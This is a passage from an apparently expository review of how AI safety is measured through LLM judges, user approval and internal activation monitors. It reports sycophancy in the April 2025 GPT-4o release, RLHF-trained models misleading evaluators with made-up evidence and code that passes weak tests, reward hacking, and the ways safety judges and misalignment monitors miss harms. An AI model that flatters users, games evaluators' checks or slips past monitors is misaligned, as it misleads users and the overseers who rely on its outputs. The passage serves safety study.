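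Three pairs are still far too few to establish a trial-level association. The standard error of a Fisher-transformed correlation is 1/√(n − 3), which is infinite when n is 3. One of the pairs is also doubtful. The paper's appendix reports that DPO lowered the UltraChat model's safety score from 47.9 to 46.8, but the main results give the score after DPO as 48.5. That figure matches the appendix's score for a different method, IPO, so it may be a copying error. The appendix also gives the model's starting win rate as 4.4 instead of 9.2.

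The appendix adds more comparisons by applying five preference-training methods to the same UltraChat model.

| Method | Change in win rate | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | +11.3 | +0.6 |
| DPO | +9.4 | −1.1 |
| RDPO | +9.2 | −0.5 |
| ORPO | +7.1 | −4.8 |
| KTO | +6.2 | −0.5 |

The appendix's figures for UltraChat bring the total to seven interventions. All seven raised the win rate, but four lowered safety, so a developer who took a higher win rate as a sign of better safety would have been wrong more often than right.

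The seven pairs of effects nevertheless have a correlation of 0.83, because the largest gain in win rate came with the largest gain in safety. Without that one Magpie result, the correlation is 0.46. A line fitted to all seven predicts better safety only when the win rate rises by more than about 11 points. Daniels and Hughes described this problem for surrogates whose line does not pass through zero. Five of the seven effects also share a starting model, so any error in its scores affects all five. A developer would need many more interventions, with varied starting models and preference data, before relying on such a line.

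### Unequal judge error

Preference training can also distort the comparison by changing how accurately the judge scores the new model. Schultzberg analyzes this for a judge that passes or fails each answer. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If p is the true share of good answers, the judge passes

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

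If the judge is equally accurate on the old and new versions, its errors only rescale the effect of a training change:

measured effect = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true effect.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 multiplies true improvements by a factor of 0.85, so a true improvement of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. If the factor is the same for every change, the judge still ranks the changes correctly and the trial-level R² is unaffected.

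Now suppose the new version's writing style lowers the judge's sensitivity on that version's answers from 0.90 to 0.87.

| Version | True pass rate | Judge's sensitivity | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 63% | 0.90 | 58.55% |
| New, judge equally accurate | 65% | 0.90 | 60.25% |
| New, judge less sensitive | 65% | 0.87 | 58.30% |

The lower sensitivity removes 3 × 0.65 = 1.95 points from the measured pass rate, more than the 1.70 points the improvement would otherwise have added, so the true gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. The error can also hide harm. If the judge were 3 points more sensitive to the new version, a true fall from 67 to 65 percent would appear as a gain of 0.25 points.

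Testing more answers does not help, because it only makes the biased result more precise. In another of Schultzberg's examples, a true improvement of 1.6 points appears as a decline 58 percent of the time with 1,000 tasks per version, and would always appear as one with unlimited tasks.

Small differences in accuracy matter even more when bad answers are rare. Suppose a training change cuts harmful answers from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but the judge wrongly flags an extra 1 percent of the new version's safe answers. With the accuracy figures above, the measured rate of harm would rise by about 0.6 percentage points.

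A developer can measure the judge's accuracy on each version by having people label answers from both, but detecting the 3-point difference in sensitivity with 80 percent probability would require about 1,800 good answers from each version. A developer who knows only that neither kind of accuracy differs by more than 3 points between versions can still calculate a range for the true effect. In the worked example, that range runs from −3.8 to +3.2 points, so the change could have helped or hurt.

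### Judges that score safety

Developers can avoid the mismatch between quality and safety by having the judge rate safety directly, but the judge may still respond to superficial features of an answer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this with 11 judges and 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and sexual content, including child abuse material.

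They added features that should not affect the verdict. In one test, they put "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before an answer that then complied with the request, for example by writing tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. Each judge compared the original answer with the version that had the apology. The correct verdict was a tie, but under GPT-4 Turbo the version with the apology had a win rate 97 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Most of the other judges also preferred the version with the apology. Command R preferred the version without it, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

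The effects were smaller when judges compared answers from two different models, which is closer to normal use. Adding an apology to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and changing the order of the answers changed win rates by up to about 30 points. Averaging over both orders can correct for the effect of order but not for the effect of apologies. Making an answer longer without changing its meaning had little effect in these comparisons.

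The apology result matters for training because real refusals often begin with an apology. If safety training teaches a model to apologize and then comply, a judge may score the new version as safer even though its answers are as harmful as before. The judge's error would then differ between the two versions of the model.

The judges agreed with human annotators on 62 to 71 percent of comparisons, but those with higher agreement were not reliably less affected by the added features. In ordinary data, a judge can often get the right answer by checking for an apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined three judges, chosen partly because they had opposite biases. The majority vote was more reliable than most single judges but was still sensitive to apologies and answer order. All of these judges date from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

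Somewhat newer judges are still inconsistent. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it was safe, was a refusal or gave enough warnings. The responses concerned either overt harms such as violence, or advice and automated decisions in fields such as finance.

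The researchers translated the English responses into five languages and measured how consistently each judge rated the same response. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for safety verdicts on overt harms but only from 0.09 to 0.58 for verdicts on advice. Translation errors may account for some of the inconsistency.

The percentage of matching verdicts can conceal the problem. Command A's safety verdicts on advice matched 98.7 percent of the time, yet its alpha was 0.09, because it gave nearly every response the same verdict. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on responses it had written itself matched every time, apparently because it rated them all safe. A judge that rates every response safe has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Schultzberg's scaling factor is then zero, so no training change can alter the measured safety.

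The judges also applied different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields, while the other judges were more permissive. Developers have to decide what counts as safe before they can settle that disagreement, so a more accurate judge would not settle it for them.

Research on emergent misalignment has a similar problem, because many studies have a judge score answers from 0 to 100 and count those below a threshold of 30 as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Gupta and colleagues that changing the judge or the threshold can substantially change the reported rate, even for identical answers. The choice of threshold can even reverse which of two models appears more misaligned. Suppose one model scores 20 on 10% of its answers, another scores 40 on 30%, and both score 90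 on the rest. Their misalignment rates are 10% and 0% with a threshold of 30, but 10% and 30% with a threshold of 50.

Domingues and colleagues therefore use two judges from different model families. They calculate the change from before to after fine-tuning separately for each judge, then average the changes, because the judges may use the scale differently. They also check whether the ranking of models holds under 15 combinations of thresholds. Comparing each model with its starting point removes a judge's constant bias, but not a bias that appears only after fine-tuning.

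### Calibrating a judge on trusted labels

Developers can correct a cheap judge with a small number of labels from a more trusted source. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit a curve f that predicts the trusted label Y from the judge's score S, and optionally from the length of the answer. They require the predicted label never to fall as the input to this final step rises. They then estimate a model's average quality as

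average of f(S) over all answers + average of (Y − f(S)) over the labeled answers.

The second term corrects the remaining error. For example, if the curve predicts an average of 0.70 but the labels average 0.04 lower than predicted, the estimate is 0.66. To avoid understating the error, the method predicts each label with a curve fitted without it. It also refits the curve many times on resampled data so that the confidence interval reflects uncertainty about the curve.

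Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems. Three systems used Llama 3.3 70B, two with the same instructions and one with different ones. The fourth used the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the fifth gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the trusted labels.

| Measure | Uncalibrated judge | Calibrated judge |
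|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems in the right order | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| 95% intervals that contained the true value | 0% | About 95% |

With trusted labels for 5 percent of the answers and about 5,000 prompts, the calibrated judge ordered 99 percent of the pairs correctly. Labeling everything with GPT-5 would have cost about 14 times as much. Calibration improved the ranking only modestly because the raw judge already ranked well. The main benefit of calibration was an accurate measure of uncertainty. A developer who relies on an interval that never contains the true value can easily misjudge whether a small difference is real.

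A curve fitted to one system may not hold for another. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking this by labeling roughly 50 to 200 answers from each new system and testing whether the average error is zero. The curve passed for three of the four other systems, but it overestimated the quality of the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini also overrated its own answers by 0.065.

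The check caught these failures, which is encouraging, but it also showed that calibration worked least well on the system that behaved worst, and safety work most needs a judge for such systems. The study measured general answer quality, and its trusted labels came from a language model, GPT-5. Calibration will preserve any error that GPT-5 shares with the judge. The study also covered only five systems, two of them nearly identical, so it is a limited test of whether the method could rank the similar checkpoints that developers often have to choose between.

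Calibration can also fail if the labeled answers are unrepresentative. Landesberg and Narayan compared their method with one that corrects for sensitivity and specificity, much as Schultzberg suggests. When the labeled and test data had the same mix of outcomes, their intervals were nine times narrower than the other method's. When they changed the share of positive cases in the labeled data from about half to 30 or 70 percent, their estimate was off by 0.14, while the other method's error stayed below 0.01. A safety team that labels extra harmful answers because random samples contain so few would create this mismatch unless it adjusted for how it chose them.

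Random samples, by contrast, can miss rare harmful answers. If a new version gives a seriously harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a random sample of 200 labeled answers has only an 18 percent chance of including one. The judge's average error could then look close to zero even if the judge misses every serious case. A developer can label more of the answers most likely to be harmful and weight them to account for their probability of selection, but this works only if some signal other than the judge's score helps find those answers.

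## Approval by users and human raters

Researchers usually check reward models and model judges against people's preferences, so human approval often serves as the true endpoint. In one respect this is right, because a user who enjoys a conversation has gained something from it, and medical researchers likewise count how a patient feels as an outcome in its own right. But developers also take approval as a sign that an answer was correct and left the user better off. Approval is only a surrogate for those outcomes, and in April 2025 OpenAI misjudged a new version of GPT-4o by relying on it.

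### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

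Before OpenAI released the update, offline tests generally looked good, especially those of behavior, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no sycophancy test, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and released the update because users had responded well.

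The rollout finished on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem from early usage and user feedback. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

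OpenAI trusted approval in the live comparison, which it assessed partly through thumbs ratings. The update had also trained the model on thumbs ratings, so the comparison was not an independent check on that training. No test covered whether the answers distorted users' judgment or encouraged bad decisions, which was the outcome that went wrong. It is unclear how much the thumbs reward contributed, since OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

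OpenAI then changed its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when live comparisons look good. It began adding sycophancy tests, gave expert testers' impressions more weight and planned an optional early trial for some releases. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That measure could capture regrets that an immediate rating misses, but it is still a form of approval. The new sycophancy tests need validation too. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that researchers have more to learn about how benchmark scores for sycophancy relate to what people experience.

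### How training on approval amplifies flattery

Even a slight preference for flattery can have a large effect on a trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes an idealized case in which the reward model has unlimited data and training finds the best possible policy under a KL penalty. Sycophancy still grows, because it comes from the preferences themselves, not from errors in fitting them.

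To see how, suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to an equally good candid one 60 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The best policy then multiplies the odds of flattery by

e^(0.41/β),

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the model flattered users 20 percent of the time before training, it would do so 27 percent of the time with β at 1, and 94 percent of the time with β at 0.1. Collecting more ratings from the same people would not help, because the reward model already matches their preferences exactly.

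The timing of ratings causes further problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes production chat models whose developers trained separate models to predict whether users would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation. These predictions correlated highly with the developers' preference reward model but were poor training targets. Users often leave clarifying questions unrated and rate only the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favored long answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. After a failed experiment, the developers used these predictions only to help rank candidate responses.

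*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a live test of a reward based on predicted "Love" reactions from users, with at least a million prompts for each version of a model. Moderate training on this reward raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7 percent, and aggressive training raised it by 28 percent. The aggressively trained version also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because users give praise when they say goodbye. A developer comparing the versions by their rate of Love reactions would have chosen that one.

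### Approval against correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes answers better or only more convincing. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

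For the questions, the researchers trained the model with PPO on two reward models in turn. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

Evaluators then judged answers to 250 problems per task. The 35 people who judged the arguments had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model had produced each answer.

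| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. If it had stayed exactly the same, the share of all answers that evaluators wrongly approved would have risen by

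(rise in approval + rise in error rate) / 2.

For the programs, this is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.4 points, so wrong programs would account for the entire rise in approval. For the questions, it is 8.4 points with the general reward and 10.8 points with the task-specific one. The 10.8 points exceed the rise in approval because evaluators would also have rejected more correct answers.

After training, the models' errors were harder to notice. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence they made up was more plausible. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could still pass every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong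 answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

These models were small by current standards, and the three-minute time limit for the questions was severe. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. More time might have narrowed the gap, but members of the public who rate chatbots may spend only about a minute on each judgment.

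### Approval against users' interests

Personal advice is harder to check than a program, because there is often no correct answer to compare it with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 11 models affirm what users have done. The models sided with the poster an average of 51 percent of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

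They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic replies, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Rated quality of the reply | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
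|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with varied tone | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with varied claims about who wrote the reply | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In every experiment, the replies that people rated higher made them less willing to apologize or change their behavior. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, they apologized or admitted fault in 75 percent of the letters after a critical reply and 50 percent after a sycophantic one. People often described the sycophantic model as objective or fair, so their ratings were unlikely to reveal the problem.

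The experiments had no neutral condition. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o in the live chats to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as morally unacceptable, so some of the difference in results may come from the critical version pushing people to apologize. The live chats also concerned deliberately ambiguous conflicts, where an apology was not always due. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, because Reddit readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong. All three experiments measured intentions after a single exchange rather than what people later did.

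In another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. Afterward, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These participants tended to say that it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than those who preferred another AI to say that their choice had given the most useful advice.

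*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from ordinary use during one week of December 2025. It looked for the potential to disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgments or taking over decisions that should reflect their values. The most common severe form was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076 percent of conversations. In some of these, the model confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them.

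Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Among conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgment. The signs of such actions often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings are partly to be expected. Still, the contrast suggests that ratings reflect only the harm that users notice.

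The link between disempowering potential and user ratings is a correlation across conversations that users chose to rate. A conversation with disempowering potential may also have helped the user, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. The researchers therefore also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, using it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share of chosen answers that were disempowering. The preference model's broader criteria may have removed the bias in raw user ratings, but they did not protect against disempowering answers.

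### What approval can tell developers

Approval carries information about quality. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators' verdicts correlated with correctness at 0.49. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped it recognize the sycophantic release within two days. Users are the best judges of some questions, such as whether an answer addressed what they meant or had a tone they could tolerate.

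Approval is most trustworthy when the user soon learns the result. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula can see whether it works, but someone who asks whether a partner is manipulative may never find out. The same model can therefore receive equally high ratings for good formulas and for harmful relationship advice. A developer could analyze ratings for these kinds of request separately and give little weight to ratings of answers that users cannot check.

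Live comparisons can also mislead because users adapt to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) notes that a model can raise its ratings without answering any given prompt better, for example by suggesting easy follow-up tasks or discouraging difficult ones. Short comparisons can understate an improvement, since people need time to discover what a new model can do.

By Prentice's definition, approval was not a surrogate for correctness in Wen and colleagues' experiments, because training raised approval but left correctness almost unchanged. Approval also failed Prentice's fourth criterion, because an approved program was less likely to be correct if it came from the trained model. The problem was worse in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where approval and willingness to repair a conflict moved in opposite directions. No study here covers enough different interventions to estimate a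 trial-level association, but these results suggest that the association depends on how an intervention raises approval. Approval and benefit to the user may rise together when answers become more accurate, but making answers more agreeable can raise approval while harming the user.

A developer who trains on approval therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the same raters alone. Experts with ample time and reference answers could identify wrong answers from the old and new versions, and the developer could then measure how often ordinary raters accept them. With about 110 wrong answers from each version, the developer would have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the 5 percent significance level, a rise as large as the one for programs, from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

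## Measurements inside the model

Loss, reward, win rates and approval all depend on text, either the training examples or the model's answers. A developer with access to the weights can also measure what happens inside the model as it processes a prompt. Several research groups have found internal changes that closely accompany emergent misalignment. The most thoroughly tested monitor of this kind takes little compute, but it detects misalignment at about the time it appears in the model's answers, so it gives little warning.

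### Activations and trait directions

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of them. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. To find the direction, researchers record activations when the model displays the trait and when it does not, average each set, and subtract one average from the other.

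Suppose there were only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 1) with the trait and (1, −2) without it. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). A model's projection onto this direction is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second.

| Model | Average activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| After fine-tuning on dataset A | (4, 2) | 4.4 |
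| After fine-tuning on dataset B | (5, −3) | 2.2 |

Dataset A doubles the activations' projection onto the trait direction. Dataset B moves the activations more than twice as far, but at right angles to that direction, so the projection does not change.

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues used this approach to find "persona vectors" for traits such as evil and sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The model answers questions under one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the prompt. The vector is the difference between the average activations on the remaining answers from each prompt. Researchers have used such vectors to steer models, monitor fine-tuning and filter training data.

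Persona vectors form early in pretraining but keep changing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract them from the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 after 0.22 percent of pretraining, and these early vectors still steered the finished chat model. The earliest vectors, though, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle) with those from the end of pretraining. A fixed direction may therefore become a less accurate measure over a long training run, even if it still influences behavior.

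### The toxic persona feature

Researchers can also look for what changed most inside a model, without choosing a trait in advance. In OpenAI's 2025 study of persona features, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that became more active when GPT-4o learned to give bad advice. They then tested whether adding or subtracting each feature changed the model's behavior.

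The most influential feature responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made such answers less frequent. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows the feature affects the outcome. In the main experiments, the feature's activity also perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, although the researchers had chosen the feature using some of the same models.

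The toxic persona feature accounts for only part of the misbehavior. Adding it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make its answers less accurate, whereas adding a feature related to sarcasm did reduce accuracy. The toxic persona feature is therefore like a medical surrogate that is on only one of several paths to the outcome.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the feature could reveal a problem that ordinary tests miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad data. The feature became substantially more active when 5 percent of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

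This experiment compared finished models trained on different data, so it does not show that the feature rises earlier within a single training run. The rise at 5 percent may have been a false alarm or a sign of harm that the 44 test questions missed. Another experiment gives some support for the second explanation. GPT-4o models trained on examples of reward hacking also scored zero on the main test, but the feature was more active in them than in comparison models, and further tests found more deception.

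The toxic persona feature can also stay fairly inactive when a model gives misaligned answers. This happened when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers and some versions became incoherent and misaligned. The researchers think this was a different effect from emergent misalignment, but a developer who monitored only this feature would still have missed the misaligned answers.

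The "toxic persona" interpretation may also be incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used a questionnaire about moral values to compare models trained on insecure code with models told to play toxic characters. The role-playing models consistently scored low on care and fairness, while the insecure-code models still scored high. None of the toxic characters reproduced the insecure-code models' answers. The feature could still be a useful measure even if its name poorly describes what went wrong.

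### A monitor based on seven traits

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built one monitor from directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They extracted each direction from the original model by asking it 30 questions under five instructions that encouraged the trait and five that discouraged it.

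During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every 10 steps and averaged the activations at the end of each prompt. They then calculated how far this average had moved along each direction since training began:

shift along a trait = current projection − original projection.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, used the seven shifts to predict the rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate exceeded 6 percent. The researchers measured the actual rate by having GPT-4o score the model's answers to 72 questions.

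The researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each dataset. They calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three others: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations.

The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones. The table compares the monitor with other measures on the same checkpoints.

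| Measure | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Overall size of activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Fine-tuning loss missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the persona vector from prompts released by Chen and colleagues, and it missed few dangerous checkpoints but raised many false alarms. Seven directions for unrelated concepts such as formality and humor missed 36.9 percent of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters.

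Accuracy also depends on the statistical method. A simple linear method applied to the same seven shifts missed 16.6 percent of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 21.1 percent of safe ones.

Another experiment tested whether the monitor just detects large changes. The researchers fine-tuned each model on answers that endorsed reckless behavior in extreme sports, and separately on safety-conscious answers to the same prompts. In Llama, the safe answers moved the activations 72 percent as far along the trait directions as the reckless ones did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21 percent as high. None of Llama's answers were misaligned after training on the safe data, compared with 22.2 percent after training on the reckless data. The pattern of shifts across the traits therefore adds information about misalignment beyond their overall size.

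### Fine-tuning runs as trials

Each fine-tuning run can count as a trial, with the original model as the control. The shift in activations is the effect on the surrogate, and the increase in misaligned answers is the effect on the outcome. At the end of the 36 test runs, Nghiem and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the predicted and measured rates of misaligned answers. Because the original models gave few misaligned answers, this is close to a trial-level association, with an R² of about 0.89.

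The runs cover only 12 combinations of model and dataset, each repeated with three seeds. Treating all the runs as independent gives a 95 percent interval for the correlation of about 0.89 to 0.97. But if the repeats add little information, the interval is closer to 0.80 to 0.98, and its lower end is below IQWiG's 0.85 standard for a high association.

The association also applies to a narrow class of interventions. All the main runs fine-tuned an already aligned chat model for about 120 steps on 1,000 examples, updating only a small added set of weights. Two of the three test datasets contained bad advice, much like the medical advice used for calibration. The third contained number sequences and caused little misalignment. Part of the high correlation could therefore come from separating harmful datasets from harmless ones, which is the problem Schultzberg describes with pooling unlike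 interventions.

This similarity greatly affects how many dangerous checkpoints the monitor misses. When calibrated without the medical data, it missed 85 percent of dangerous checkpoints from medical fine-tuning in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. In a later analysis, Nghiem and colleagues removed all three advice datasets from calibration but added the reckless sports data, and the monitor missed only 7.6 percent of dangerous advice checkpoints. When they also removed the sports data, it missed 68 percent. Calibration data need to include enough training that makes the model misaligned, even if that training covers a different topic.

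### How much warning the monitor gives

In 24 of the test runs, both the predicted and the measured rate of misaligned answers eventually exceeded 6 percent. The predicted rate crossed that threshold first in 4 runs, by 20 steps in one and 10 steps in the other three. Both rates crossed it at the same checkpoint in 16 runs, and the predicted rate crossed it 10 steps late in the remaining 4. On average, the predicted rate crossed 0.4 steps early, although the checkpoints were 10 steps apart.

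The researchers fitted the monitor to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, so even a perfect monitor would raise the alarm exactly when the rate crossed 6 percent. To get earlier warnings, a developer could try fitting a monitor to the rate 10 or 20 steps later.

The measured crossing point is uncertain. With 72 scored answers, a checkpoint is below the threshold if four are misaligned and above it if five are. If the true rate were 6 percent, the standard error would be about 2.8 percentage points. Some alarms may therefore appear early or late because of chance in the behavioral test. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, which suggests that the monitor sometimes detected a real change slightly before the test did.

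The monitor's main advantage is that it is easier to run than the behavioral test. It needs only the activations for a fixed set of prompts, whereas the behavioral test requires the model to write answers and a judge to score them. A developer could use the monitor at every checkpoint and run fuller tests when it flags a problem. But building the monitor requires many labeled training runs, and it cannot replace a final safety test.

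### Where the calibration fails

A change in the training method can make the threshold wrong even if the monitor still ranks checkpoints well. Nghiem and colleagues applied their monitor to runs that updated all the model's weights. Activations moved much faster in these runs, and the monitor missed 21.7 percent of dangerous checkpoints. Lowering the threshold would have reduced this to 8.9 percent, but the researchers needed the behavioral results to find the right threshold.

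Results on 14-billion-parameter models were inconsistent. A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed no dangerous checkpoints in Phi-4 but missed all of them in Qwen 2.5. After recalibration on that Qwen model, it missed 16.4 percent. It also raised no alarms when fine-tuning started from an already misaligned model. The monitor measures change from the starting model, so it may have little to detect in such cases.

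Changing the judge had less effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rescored the answers, it classified the final checkpoints of all 36 test runs the same way as GPT-4o. But both judges measured one overall rate of misalignment, and Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways, so a monitor fitted to that rate may not show which kind of harm has increased.

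Short, narrow fine-tuning may also be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that an AI agent could use changes in a model's activations to identify what it had been fine-tuned on. The agent could do this even when the comparison also included the changes from turning a base model into a chat model. Training on a broad mixture of tasks may leave a less distinctive pattern. Developers would need to test these monitors on long, varied training runs before relying on them for leading models.

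### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that the reward does not mention if answers with the trait happen to score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s measure the trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If an answer's trait score stays fixed, then

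change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s.

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. A training step makes each flattering answer 10 percent more likely and each non-flattering answer 10 percent less likely. The covariance between whether an answer flatters and its relative change in probability is 0.05, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50 to 55 percent.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to solve arithmetic word problems. They tracked 15 internal features, and the change the equation calculated at each step had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured change. However, calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the step, so the equation can't forecast changes. The researchers describe it as a tool for accounting for changes that have already happened.

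A simpler measure, each feature's association with reward before training, partly predicted how the feature would change. Features associated with higher reward generally became more active, and those associated with lower reward became less active. Most of the change happened in the first five of 20 steps, although the model continued to improve at the task. A developer could therefore check before training which harmful traits are associated with high reward.

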